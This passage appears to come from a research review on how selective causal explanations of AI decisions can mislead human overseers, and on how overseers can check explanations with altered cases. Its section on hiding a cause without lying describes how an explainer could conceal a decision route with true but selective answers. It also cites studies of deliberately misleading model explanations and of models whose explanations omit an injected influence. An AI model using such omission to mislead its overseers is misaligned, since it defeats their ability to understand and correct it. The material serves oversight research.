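The messages may also have drawn attention to minor features, whatever people took "because" to mean. If the dotted boxes did as much harm on their own, the meaning of "because" would not matter much. Konuk favours this account but doesn't expect every badly chosen cause to hurt. In the thesis's tennis example, a medical student who knows little about the game might notice that a player's injured shoulder is weakening the backhand, and point this out to a tennis expert who had missed it. Explanations can also narrow attention too much. In Konuk's simulations, even selective explanations left the learner worse off than no explanation when they directed attention very strongly.

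Finally, readers may have looked for a pattern in the choice of causes, which was arbitrary. This was hard to notice because a repeated draw always came with the same cause, so the choice looked deliberate. If the computer had picked afresh each time, someone who saw the loss with A and B coloured four times would have had an 87.5% chance of reading both "because of C" and "because of D", and could have worked out that either ball would have changed the result. A good test would use an explainer that follows an odd but fixed pattern, such as always naming the least important cause, and let people learn the pattern in practice games. If the explanations did harm because the choice of causes followed no pattern, the harm should fade as people learn.

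### Would a warning help?

The closest evidence on warnings comes from Nam and colleagues. Their participants learned well from a robot's explanations even though they had been warned that these were not always the most informative. They also saw the correct wiring after each of the six devices, so they could work out how the robot's explanations related to the truth. But everyone got the warning, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

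Even with the warning, people read too much into some true statements. For example, "B activated, but not because C activated" could mean either that C has no link to B or that the link runs from B to C. An ideal learner chose each of these answers in 41% to 44% of cases. People given only explanations chose the reversed link in about 32% of their responses and leaned towards no link, treating a statement about one event as a statement about the whole device.

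Research cited by Konuk gives another reason to doubt that a warning would be enough. It shows that people often reason as if others shared their beliefs, even when they know otherwise. Someone could accept that the explainer picks causes at random and still treat each cause given as the main one.

### Listing every cause

A complete list of causes would work much better in the urn game, at least for a careful reader. The complete lists are short under the strict definition of an actual cause, which allows nothing superfluous.

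| Coloured balls | Outcome | Every actual cause | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | win | C | every combination with C coloured wins |
| A, B | loss | C; D | A, B and D win without C |
| B | loss | C; A and D together | D loses without A and C |
| A, B, C, D | win | A and C together; C and D together | A and D win without B or C |

The causes missing from a list are as informative as the ones on it. If C is the only cause of the win with A and C coloured, then no change to the other three urns could have undone that win, so all eight combinations with C coloured must win. Together, the four lists determine the outcome of all 16 combinations and so leave one possible rule, whereas the draws alone leave 4,096.

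This works only if readers know that the lists are complete and draw the right conclusions from what they leave out, which people might not manage. The lists can also become very long. Suppose a rule has 20 features and the outcome needs at least 11 of them to be present. When all 20 are present, any set of ten features counts as an actual cause, because removing all ten would prevent the outcome and removing fewer would not. A single case then has 184,756 causes. Complete lists are therefore practical when few features matter, but when many do, someone has to choose which causes to include.

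### The route that selective explanations leave out

Even careful selection can leave out a route to an outcome, because it favours the usual one. When a player could have won through either C or the combination of A and D, the selective explanation is "because of C", and the reader learns nothing about the other route.

If the effect-size model explained a long series of random draws, it would name the urns this often:

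| Urn | Share of explanations that name it |
|---|---|
| C | 94.6% |
| D | 54% |
| A | 6% |
| B | never |

By the strict definition, A is an actual cause, or part of one, in 15% of draws, so explanations leave out most of its appearances. Nearly all the explanations that name A are for wins in which C's ball is white, where the win alone is enough to show that the rule isn't "C". So an explanation of a win reveals the rare route only after it has been used.

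Explanations of losses reveal more than explanations of wins. A player loses only when every route fails, so an explanation of a loss can mention a route that no win has used yet. In the urn game, "you lost because of C and D" is the only selective explanation that points to anything besides C. An overseer who suspects a hidden route should therefore ask why an outcome did *not* occur, and choose cases that came close to it. For example, a loan model that approves nearly everyone with a high income may also approve a few other people for a different reason. Explanations of its approvals will mostly mention income, but a refusal might be explained by a low income and the lack of a guarantor, which gives the overseer a reason to look at guarantors.

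### When explainer and reader disagree about what is normal

Suzy's remark that she got into medical school because she passed anatomy leads you to the right rule only if you both think anatomy was the unlikely pass. Konuk imagines a case in which you disagree. You know that the examiners mark anatomy leniently and physiology severely, but Suzy doesn't. She mentions anatomy because she thinks it was the unlikely pass. You think it was the likely one, so you wrongly infer that a single pass was enough, even though her statement is true and she chose it in the ordinary way.

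Based on the choices that Kirfel and colleagues recorded, disagreement between the explainer and the reader about which cause was unlikely moves the probability that the outcome needed both causes from 0.725 to 0.16. A reader who is unsure whether the explainer agrees can adjust for that doubt. With an 80% chance that they agree, the probability falls from 0.725 to about 0.64. With a 50% chance, it falls to exactly 0.5, and the choice of cause carries no information about whether the outcome needed both.

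An AI model and its overseer could easily disagree in this way. The model's sense of what is usual would come from its training data, and the overseer's from the cases they have seen. A feature that was rare in training may be common among the cases under review. The explanation would still correctly identify a feature that mattered, so the overseer should keep that part but not use the choice of feature to infer whether the rule combines features with "and" or "or".

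### Naming what the listener cannot see

In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley found that people who explain an event without seeing every cause often name a hidden one. In one of the paper's stories, a contestant on a cookery show finishes a main dish, a dessert or both, and the judges may or may not like each one. Participants knew which dishes the contestant had finished, whether the contestant had passed, and how often each event usually happened, but not which dishes the judges had liked. Under one rule, the contestant passed if the judges liked at least one finished dish, and under the other, the judges had to like two.

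Each participant explained 12 such outcomes by choosing one event for each. They chose an actual cause 88% of the time and a hidden event, such as the judges liking the dessert, 61% of the time.

If people do this so that the listener doesn't have to make the inference, as the researchers suspect, a listener who assumes they named the most important cause will draw the wrong conclusion. The named event may not even have happened. Suppose a contestant needs only one good dish to pass, and the judges usually like 70% of the main dishes and 50% of the desserts. If the contestant finishes both dishes and passes, the chance that the judges liked the dessert is 0.5 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 59%, so an explainer who credits the dessert would be wrong about two times in five.

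An explanation that cites a rare cause also does not always indicate an "and" rule. In the experiment in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, people favoured the rarer of the visible causes under both rules, even when a single good dish was enough. The effect-size model predicts this because each dish still has to be both finished and liked, so the "or" rule contains an "and" for each dish. A listener who took a rare cause as a sign of an "and" rule would wrongly conclude, under the "or" rule, that the contestant needed both dishes.

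The 2026 follow-up, *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution*, again found that people chose the rarer cause when the outcome needed both causes and the more common one when either was enough. The researchers needed several variants of their model to capture these choices, and they conclude that people balance a variety of considerations when they are uncertain. For an overseer, this means that an explanation citing a rare cause is good evidence of an "and" rule only when the explainer could see every cause and each route to the outcome is a single feature.

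### Hiding a cause without lying

An explainer who wants to conceal the route through A and D can answer "because of C" for all ten draws. Each answer is true if part of an actual cause counts as a cause. The answers differ from the honest selective explanations only for losses with A and B coloured, where the honest explanation is "because of C and D". Leaving out D removes the only explanation that conflicts with the rule "C". Over a long series of random draws, the explainer could truthfully answer "because of C" 94.6% of the time. The answer fails only when A and D win without C, and the outcome of that draw reveals that there is another route.

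In Harding and colleagues' account, listeners expect a speaker to choose a helpful cause. A speaker with other aims can exploit that trust and mislead them with a true explanation. In their example, a house fire needed both thatch and drought, so a roofer who wanted Bob to keep his thatch could truthfully blame the drought.

*"How do I fool you?"* by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) is an early experiment on misleading explanations of AI models. They built a model that made bail decisions partly on race and gender, then produced simplified descriptions that closely matched its decisions but misstated the reasons for them, using correlated features in place of the real ones. People with legal training were more willing to trust the model when the description left out race and gender. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out a feature can increase people's trust. It is weaker evidence about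 explanations that name only true causes, and it did not test whether people could work out the model's rule.

The artificial agents studied by Lampinen and colleagues are more relevant to that question, because they mostly adopted whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. Many people who read selective explanations of the urn game settled on "C" even though no one was trying to deceive them, so an explainer who wanted them to believe "C" would have needed to do little more.

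### Signs an overseer can look for

If the overseer asks about the same case in several separate conversations and gets different causes, the choice of causes may be arbitrary. The answers can also differ because two causes are about equally important. To distinguish these possibilities, the overseer can change each named feature in turn and see which changes affect the output.

Explanations that cite a feature when an outcome fails to occur, but never when it occurs, suggest that a route to the outcome has been omitted. In the ten draws, the selective explanations cite D as a cause of four losses and no wins. If a white ball from D helped to cause a loss, a coloured one must be able to help cause a win, so there is a way of winning that no explanation has described.

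To detect mismatched normality, the overseer can ask the explainer how common each feature is and compare the answers with a count. Another warning sign is a run of wrong predictions in which the overseer has the right features but keeps confusing "and" with "or". Hidden causes are easier to spot, because the explanation mentions something that isn't in the record of the case. The overseer should then ask how the explainer knows it happened.

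Deliberate omission is the hardest to recognise, because an honest explainer with a steady preference also leaves the same feature out every time. The overseer can ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Would this have been a win if D's ball had been coloured?" An explainer who wants to keep D hidden then has to lie or refuse, and a lie is easy to expose if the overseer can also run the altered case. Checking every feature takes one question per feature for each case, and more if features matter only in combination, so the overseer should start with losses that were close to being wins and with features that the explanations never mention.

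## Getting explanations from a real AI model and checking them

The selective explanations in the urn experiment came from a calculation that already contained the true rule. The overseer of a real model has no such calculation, and the model's own statements may be false. But the overseer can often alter a case, run the model again and see whether the output changes. The overseer can use this test to measure causes without asking the model for an explanation, or to check an explanation the model gives.

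### Measuring causes from outside

The overseer lists the features of a case, generates alternatives as in the urn game, and runs the model on each one. The overseer then names the feature or set of features that correlates most strongly with the output. If the overseer varies the features independently, this correlation estimates the effect-size score, using the model's outputs instead of a known rule's.

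An overseer who runs only a sample of the alternatives can miss rare values. In the urn game's loss with A and B coloured, for example, D's ball is coloured in only 2.7% of the alternatives. An overseer who runs 100 of them has a 6% chance of never seeing D's ball coloured, and would then learn nothing about D. It is safer to force each rare value into some of the runs and correct for this when calculating the score.

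An AI overseer could learn from the runs directly, so the explanation is mainly for a person who can't read thousands of them.

### Who decides what counts as a feature and as normal

The scores depend on choices the overseer makes before running anything. In the loss with A and B coloured, C scores 0.89 and D scores 0.42. If 90% of the balls in urn D were coloured, C would score 0.51 and D would score 0.80 for the same loss under the same rule. Two overseers could therefore name different causes for the same decision if one treats the model's training data as normal and the other treats last month's cases as normal. The plural cause "C and D" has the highest score either way, so naming both is safer when nobody is sure what is normal.

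Varying features independently can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman of 25 who went through menopause at 50. A model's answer to such a case may reveal little about how it treats real people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by taking its altered cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. But the records may not include the combination of features needed to tell two rules apart, just as the ten urn draws didn't.

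A prompt to a language model doesn't come with a list of features, so someone has to propose them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this. Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

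In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The agent renamed the two inputs and counted how often the model still got the range wrong.

| Names of the two inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
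| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Changing either name removes most of the errors, so the rule roughly requires both names. The names "upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, which suggests that the feature is "names that sound like limits" and not just the words "max" and "min". Without that test, the agent would have described the feature too narrowly. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the agent's written explanations may be partly wrong, and base their evaluations only on the measured effects of its edits.

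### Causes that depend on a step in between

People's sense of why a decision happened sometimes depends on how the system reached it. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her. If her credit were good, the bank would still reject her without looking at it. Yet most people would say that the bank rejected her because she is a woman.

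The framework reaches this answer by holding a step inside the process at its actual value. Alice never failed a credit check. If she had been a man and still hadn't failed one, she would have got the loan, so her gender is a cause. No similar choice of what to hold fixed makes her credit a cause.

An exact search for such causes has to try every combination of candidate causes and steps to keep fixed. The new framework samples combinations instead and averages the results. For a numerical outcome, leaving out a scaling factor, one version of the score is

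score = average of ( |y\* − y_N| − |y\* − y_S| ).

- y\* is the actual outcome.
- y_N is the outcome when the candidate cause changes, together with any other features in the sample.
- y_S is the outcome when the candidate keeps its actual value and only those other features change.

Suppose a house sold for $500,000. Changing its floor area and its garden would have lowered the price to $400,000, while changing only the garden would have lowered it to $480,000. This sample contributes 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 to the score of floor area. A high score means that the outcome changes when the candidate changes and otherwise stays the same.

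The analyst chooses which features can be causes, which steps the sampler can keep fixed, and how likely each alternative value is. These likelihoods bring normality into the score, as the chances of each colour did in the urn game.

Sampling allows the method to handle larger problems. In a test with known answers, the exact search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, while the sampling versions reached between 73 and 145. The sampling versions that kept some steps fixed identified the right cause more than 85% of the time on problems with up to 73 to 89 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues note that the test problem had a regular structure that suited their method.

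They also applied the framework to a deployed model, trained on millions of data points, that estimates US house prices. Domain experts helped draw a diagram of which variables affect which, and the researchers added arrows where the data contradicted it. A simplified diagram for New York has 25 variables and 99 arrows. The scores settled after about 25,000 samples, which took around an hour for 50 properties on ordinary hardware.

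This shows that the calculation is feasible for a model in commercial use, but not that its answers are right. Nobody knows the true causes of the individual prices, so the researchers could only compare their scores with those of SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. SHAP gave most of the credit to a few variables that summarise many others, while the new method spread it more widely.

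The framework requires a causal model with visible steps, which nobody has for a large language model. An overseer who only wants the decision rule may not need the steps anyway. In terms of inputs and outputs, the bank's rule is "a man with good credit", and gender and credit play the same role in it. "Because of her gender and her credit" would therefore reveal more of the rule than "because of her gender", even though the shorter answer better explains what happened to Alice.

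### Asking the model

An overseer can get a self-explanation by asking the model one question. The explanation can mention a feature that the overseer never thought of altering, but it may be false. Researchers usually test self-explanations by counterfactual simulation. A predictor, which is a person or another language model, sees a case and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer an altered version of the case. If the guesses are more accurate when the predictor also sees the explanation, the explanation contains useful information about the model's behaviour.

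Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave or which group a self-driving car should hit. Five other language models acted as predictors. The researchers measured

normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

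If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. Self-explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% is impossible because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6% and the maximum possible was 77.8%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. When the models predicted people's income, their explanations misled most often if the altered case had a different education level or occupation, while changes of race or sex made no difference. Here the models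 seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed relevant features, rather than hiding a bias.

Most of the gain also didn't depend on a model explaining its own answer. When the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained. In the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was consistent across five model families, so self-explanations do seem to contain some information that another model's explanations lack, but a second model could supply most of the benefit to the overseer.

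People gained less from explanations in Hong and Roth's (2026) study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* In it, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

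Language models used as predictors seemed to gain far more than the volunteers, about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and the volunteers could not. In one typical comparison, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% overall, but only from 86% to 88% on the questions it answered. If each refusal had counted as half a correct answer, the overall gain would have been about 7 points.

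*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected an answer. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

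| What the predictor saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| The most influential sentence and word, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

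The predictor prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage, so an explanation could help by revealing what the passage said, even if it revealed nothing about the model. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed a date. Given the model's reasoning about the earlier question, which mentioned that the passage covered only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the predictor correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Reasoning from one of the other models again gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

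The August study by Karvonen and colleagues found that seeing a model's ordinary self-explanation did not make any of five predictors, which varied in strength, more accurate. Each predictor read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The study covered Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

The researchers then used the agent's findings to train both models to explain their behaviour and cite supporting edits. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the models' confident, specific claims were often false. Three tools that read a model's internal activations didn't help a strong predictor either.

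Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Afterwards they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. Without training, such answers can be useless. The researchers had the models judge moral dilemmas after hearing the user's opinion, then asked whether they would have decided differently without it. The untrained Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, and the untrained Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. An overseer who plans to ask about a feature that the explanations leave out should first check that the model gives both answers and that they are correct.

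### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model did | How the altered cases arose | Effect of ordinary self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Decided cases with a short list of features | Mostly real records, with at most two features different | Normalised gain of 11% to 36.5% |
| Hong and Roth, January | Answered yes-or-no questions | Seven ways of rewriting the question | 2 points for people, about 15 or 30 for language models |
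| Hong and Roth, June | Answered questions about a passage | Another question about the same passage | 3 to 24 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Did something unexpected in an open conversation | Edits that an AI agent thought worth testing | None |

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast between the positive result of Mayne and colleagues and the negative one in August. If a model cites high blood sugar as its reason for predicting diabetes, the predictor can immediately check whether the altered case has high blood sugar. The August conversations were long and contained many possible causes, and the system had selected these conversations because the behaviour was surprising. Gemma gave the wrong range without detecting an error, so it was unlikely to identify the names of the inputs as the cause. The choice of model is a less likely reason for the contrast, since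 Qwen models did well in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

Results also depend on how the test cases are altered. In the January study, people without explanations were right 82% of the time when the new question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Explanations changed accuracy by anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 6-point gain, depending on the type of alteration. In the August study, even the edits that had no effect were ones the agent had identified as promising, so a plausible but wrong explanation could easily support them.

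Explanations also help less when the model is already predictable. The strongest predictors in August did well from the conversation alone, so a false explanation was more likely to spoil a correct guess than a true one was to fix a wrong guess. This can't be the whole reason for the negative result, because ordinary self-explanations didn't help the weak predictors either.

Some of the largest gains come from the tests that are hardest to interpret, where predictors could decline to answer or hadn't seen the passage. Mayne and colleagues' results are the best evidence that self-explanations can help an overseer, at least for decisions based on a short list of known features. When a model behaves surprisingly in open conversation, altering the prompt is a more reliable way to find the cause than asking the model.

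### Whether any study varied selectiveness

None of these four studies compared selective explanations with unselective ones. The June study came closest. For one model, showing the predictor the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. But a random sentence often isn't an actual cause of the answer, so this comparison doesn't test unselective explanations.

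The June study also varied the number of sentences in the explanation. Increasing it from one to three raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. But because the predictor didn't have the passage, the extra sentences may have helped simply by letting it read more of the passage.

To repeat the urn comparison with a real model, researchers could first measure the causes of its decisions from outside the model. They could then give some predictors the highest-scoring cause and others a randomly chosen actual cause, using the same wording and showing everyone the full case.

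### Checking an explanation

An overseer who can run altered cases can check explanations in the following way:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction that could fail. "Refused because of the low income" becomes "with a high income and everything else the same, the model will approve". Write it down before running anything.
2. Change only the feature that the explanation names, and keep the case realistic. For a plural cause, change each feature separately and then all of them together.
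3. If the model's answers vary, run the original and the altered case several times each.
4. As a control, make a change of similar size to a feature that the explanation doesn't mention.
5. Count the prediction as correct, failed or unclear, using limits set in advance.
6. Repeat this for many explanations and calculate the share that failed, separately for each kind of case.

Karvonen and colleagues counted a claimed cause as real if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. A gap between the two limits is sensible because 30 runs of each version can leave a margin of error of up to 25 points. In the randomNum example, renaming the inputs cut the errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. As a control, the agent showed the model the function without the code around it. The model was still wrong 93% of the time,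 so the surrounding code wasn't the cause.

An explanation can be true even if a prediction based on it fails. In the urn game's win with all four balls coloured, "because of C" is true, but changing C's ball alone doesn't undo the win. The overseer should therefore keep the named feature changed and change other features one at a time. With C's ball white, changing either A's or D's ball turns the win into a loss, which reveals the second route to a win.

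A correct prediction confirms that the named feature matters, but other features may matter just as much. If the control changes the output as often as the named feature does, either the explanation has left out something important or the model's answer to this case is unstable.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines how a control can overturn an apparently strong result. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, nearly all of their explanations failed to identify this influence. Three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

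The expert's opinion might still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in each model's activations that encoded which answer the expert had named. In one model, the pattern recovered this almost perfectly, and altering it shifted the model's explanation. But a pattern built in the same way from scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's answer, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The proposed standard therefore counts only the excess over a matched control:

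specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

If little or nothing is left, the right conclusion is that the influence is not established, since it might run through a part of the model that nobody tested. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the result is in doubt because the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. An overseer who alters inputs should watch for the same problem. For example, cutting an applicant's income by 90% and adding a year to their age does not fairly compare the effects of income and age.

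Eftekharizadeh also fixed the controls and the rules for judging them before looking at the final test data. An overseer who keeps trying edits until one agrees with the explanation will find support for almost any explanation. It is better to choose cases at random, count every check and run enough of them, because if 7% of a model's explanations are misleading, there is an 11% chance that 30 checks will find none.

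The failure rate applies only to cases like the ones the overseer checked. Mayne and colleagues point out that their models had no clear reason to misreport, and that a model trying to hide its reasoning might behave differently. Within those limits, the overseer can use the rate when inferring a rule from explanations. The urn example's figure of one random message in 20 was only a guess, and a measured failure rate would be a better starting point.

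## Testing whether an overseer has found the rule

Checking explanations one at a time shows how far an overseer can rely on them, but not whether the overseer has worked out the right rule. Three tests can check this. In forward simulation, the overseer predicts the model's output on a new case. In counterfactual simulation, the overseer predicts how the model would respond to an altered case. In the third test, the overseer states the rule in words. An overseer can pass one of these tests and fail another.

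### What each test can miss

Forward simulation misses an overseer's mistakes on cases that aren't in the test, and a random sample contains few rare cases. A predictor can also score well by using knowledge that has nothing to do with the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They picked test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors given only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70%. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation or example of its behaviour, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both models.

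Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. A dummy explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for scored higher than the other methods, although it contained no information about the classifier. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy explanation as a check, and testing on more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. An overseer's test should likewise include many cases in which the model does something a sensible person would not.

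The results of counterfactual simulation depend on which features the tester changes. A tester who changes only the features that the overseer already considers important may never find others that matter. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only together. If all four balls in the urn game are white, changing A or D alone makes no difference, but changing both wins the game.

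A rule stated in words covers every case, including untested ones, but it can be hard to score. For example, "It mostly depends on C" could describe either the rule "C" or the true rule. Navarre and colleagues avoided this problem by inferring each person's rule from their 16 predictions, but collecting a prediction for every case is impractical when there are many features.

### An overseer who believes "C"

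Suppose an overseer of the four-urn game believes the rule "C". This is right for 14 of the 16 combinations and for 94.6% of ordinary draws, but wrong whenever A and D win without C. How soon a test exposes the mistake depends on how the tester chooses the cases:

| Test | How often the overseer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Predict the outcome of a random draw | 5.4% |
| Predict the outcome of each combination once | 12.5% |
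| Predict whether changing one ball, from an urn picked at random, changes the outcome of a random draw | 17.25% |
| The same, always changing C's ball | 9% |
| The same, always changing D's ball | 54% |

This overseer would get full marks in a forward simulation with 20 random draws about a third of the time. Altered cases work better because D's ball is rarely coloured in a random draw, but the tester changes it as often as any other ball. Changing D's ball exposes the mistake whenever A's ball is coloured and C's is white, which happens in 54% of draws. The overseer has about a 10% chance of making no mistake over three such changes, compared with 85% over three random draws.

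### Choosing cases that would expose a wrong rule

The tester in that example knew that D was the feature to change. An overseer checking their own belief doesn't know this, but can work out good test cases from the belief itself. To believe the rule "C" is to believe two things: that a coloured ball from C is enough alone, and that no other balls are enough without it. The hardest test of each is as follows:

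- Colour C's ball and leave the other three white. The player should win.
- Colour the other three balls and leave C's white. The player should lose.

The player wins both times, so the belief is wrong.

These are the best two cases to try if the overseer can assume that a coloured ball never turns a win into a loss. Under that assumption, "C" and 30 other rules fit the ten draws. Each of the two cases separates "C" from 25 of the others, and none of them gives the same result as "C" on both. The next best case separates "C" from only 14. Without the assumption, every unseen combination splits the rules that fit into two equal groups, so no test case is better than another.

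The same method works for longer rules. For each route to a win, the overseer colours only the balls on that route and expects a win. They then find each smallest set of white balls that would block every route, colour all the other balls, and expect a loss. For the true rule, "A and D, or C", this gives four cases:

| Coloured balls | White balls | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | B, C | win |
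| C | A, B, D | win |
| A, B | C, D | loss |
| B, D | A, C | loss |

If all four predictions hold, no other rule fits, again assuming that a coloured ball never hurts. The method also catches mistakes that random draws rarely reveal. Someone who believes the rule is "C or D" predicts 99.4% of draws correctly and has a 55% chance of getting 100 random draws in a row right. A single draw with only D's ball coloured would prove them wrong.

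The number of cases can grow quickly. A rule with ten separate routes of two features each has 1,024 smallest blocking sets. For a real model, the overseer also must know which value of each feature favours the outcome. If high income usually helps an applicant but sometimes counts against them, passing these tests does not prove that the overseer has found the right rule.

### Predicting well without being able to name the rule

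Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, collected predictions and descriptions in words from 200 people. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. Each line contained a bump or a dip covering 15% of its length, which alone determined the class. Random peaks and valleys of a similar size made the bump or dip hard to find, so a heatmap, a coloured overlay, marked the part that mattered. The researchers generated the lines and fixed the classes themselves, without using an AI model.

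One group saw an accurate heatmap, which overlapped the bump or dip by 100%. The other three groups saw heatmaps displaced so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the classes of 20 more without feedback. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the rule |
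|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with 70% or 55% overlap clearly did worse than those with 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Within the 100% group, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, which the averages don't show.

In that group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. Someone guessing would do this about once in 170 attempts, so nearly all of them must have learned something. But only 12 named the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern.

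The opposite failure was more common at 85% overlap. Of the 17 people who named the rule, only eight predicted at least 16 lines correctly. The scoring may explain part of this gap, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the rule. Some lines may also have been ambiguous even to someone who applied the rule perfectly.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for either test. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed.

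Every group had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether heatmaps are better than observation alone. An overlap of 85% means that every heatmap was slightly misplaced, not that 15% of the explanations were false. The heatmap stayed on the screen during the final predictions, so a good score may partly reflect skill at reading heatmaps. A tester should remove the explanations before the final predictions to find out what an overseer has learned about the rule.

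### Rules against weights

An overseer who states a rule also has to choose a form for it, such as a set of if-then rules or a set of weights. With weights, each feature adds or subtracts points, and the total decides the output. The rule of the four-urn game can be written in either form. As weights, C is worth two points, A and D are worth one each, and two points are enough to win.

Some rules, such as "A and B, or C and D", can't be written exactly as weights. If A and B together reach the winning total, and so do C and D, then all four add up to at least twice that total. So either A and C together, or B and D together, must also reach it, although neither pair should win.

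Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared rules and weights as explanations of a whole model rather than of single decisions. Their 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. Some saw a decision tree, which is a branching set of if-then rules, others saw weights, and others saw a mixture. Each participant did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

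| Test | With rules | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forward simulation, wines, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual simulation, wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked better on the mushroom data, perhaps partly because it had more relationships that weights can't express. The decision tree for mushrooms was also slightly smaller. But rules were harder to remember than weights. When people could no longer see the tree, their accuracy on mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9%, while people given weights did about as well from memory as they had with the weights in view.

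Participants were less accurate on the counterfactual trials, where they had to choose one feature and change it so that the network's answer changed. This is harder than predicting the result of a given change. The explanations also only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the selected cases. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the network's real boundaries were some distance from those in the explanations. An overseer can therefore read an explanation correctly and still fail a counterfactual test if the explanation is wrong near the boundary.

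### Calculating in advance how much an explanation could help

Before running a test, an experimenter can calculate how much room there is for an explanation to improve the results. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose comparing three scores:

- the baseline, which is the best score possible without looking at the individual case;
- the benchmark, which is the best score possible for someone who sees every feature and knows how the features relate to the right answer;
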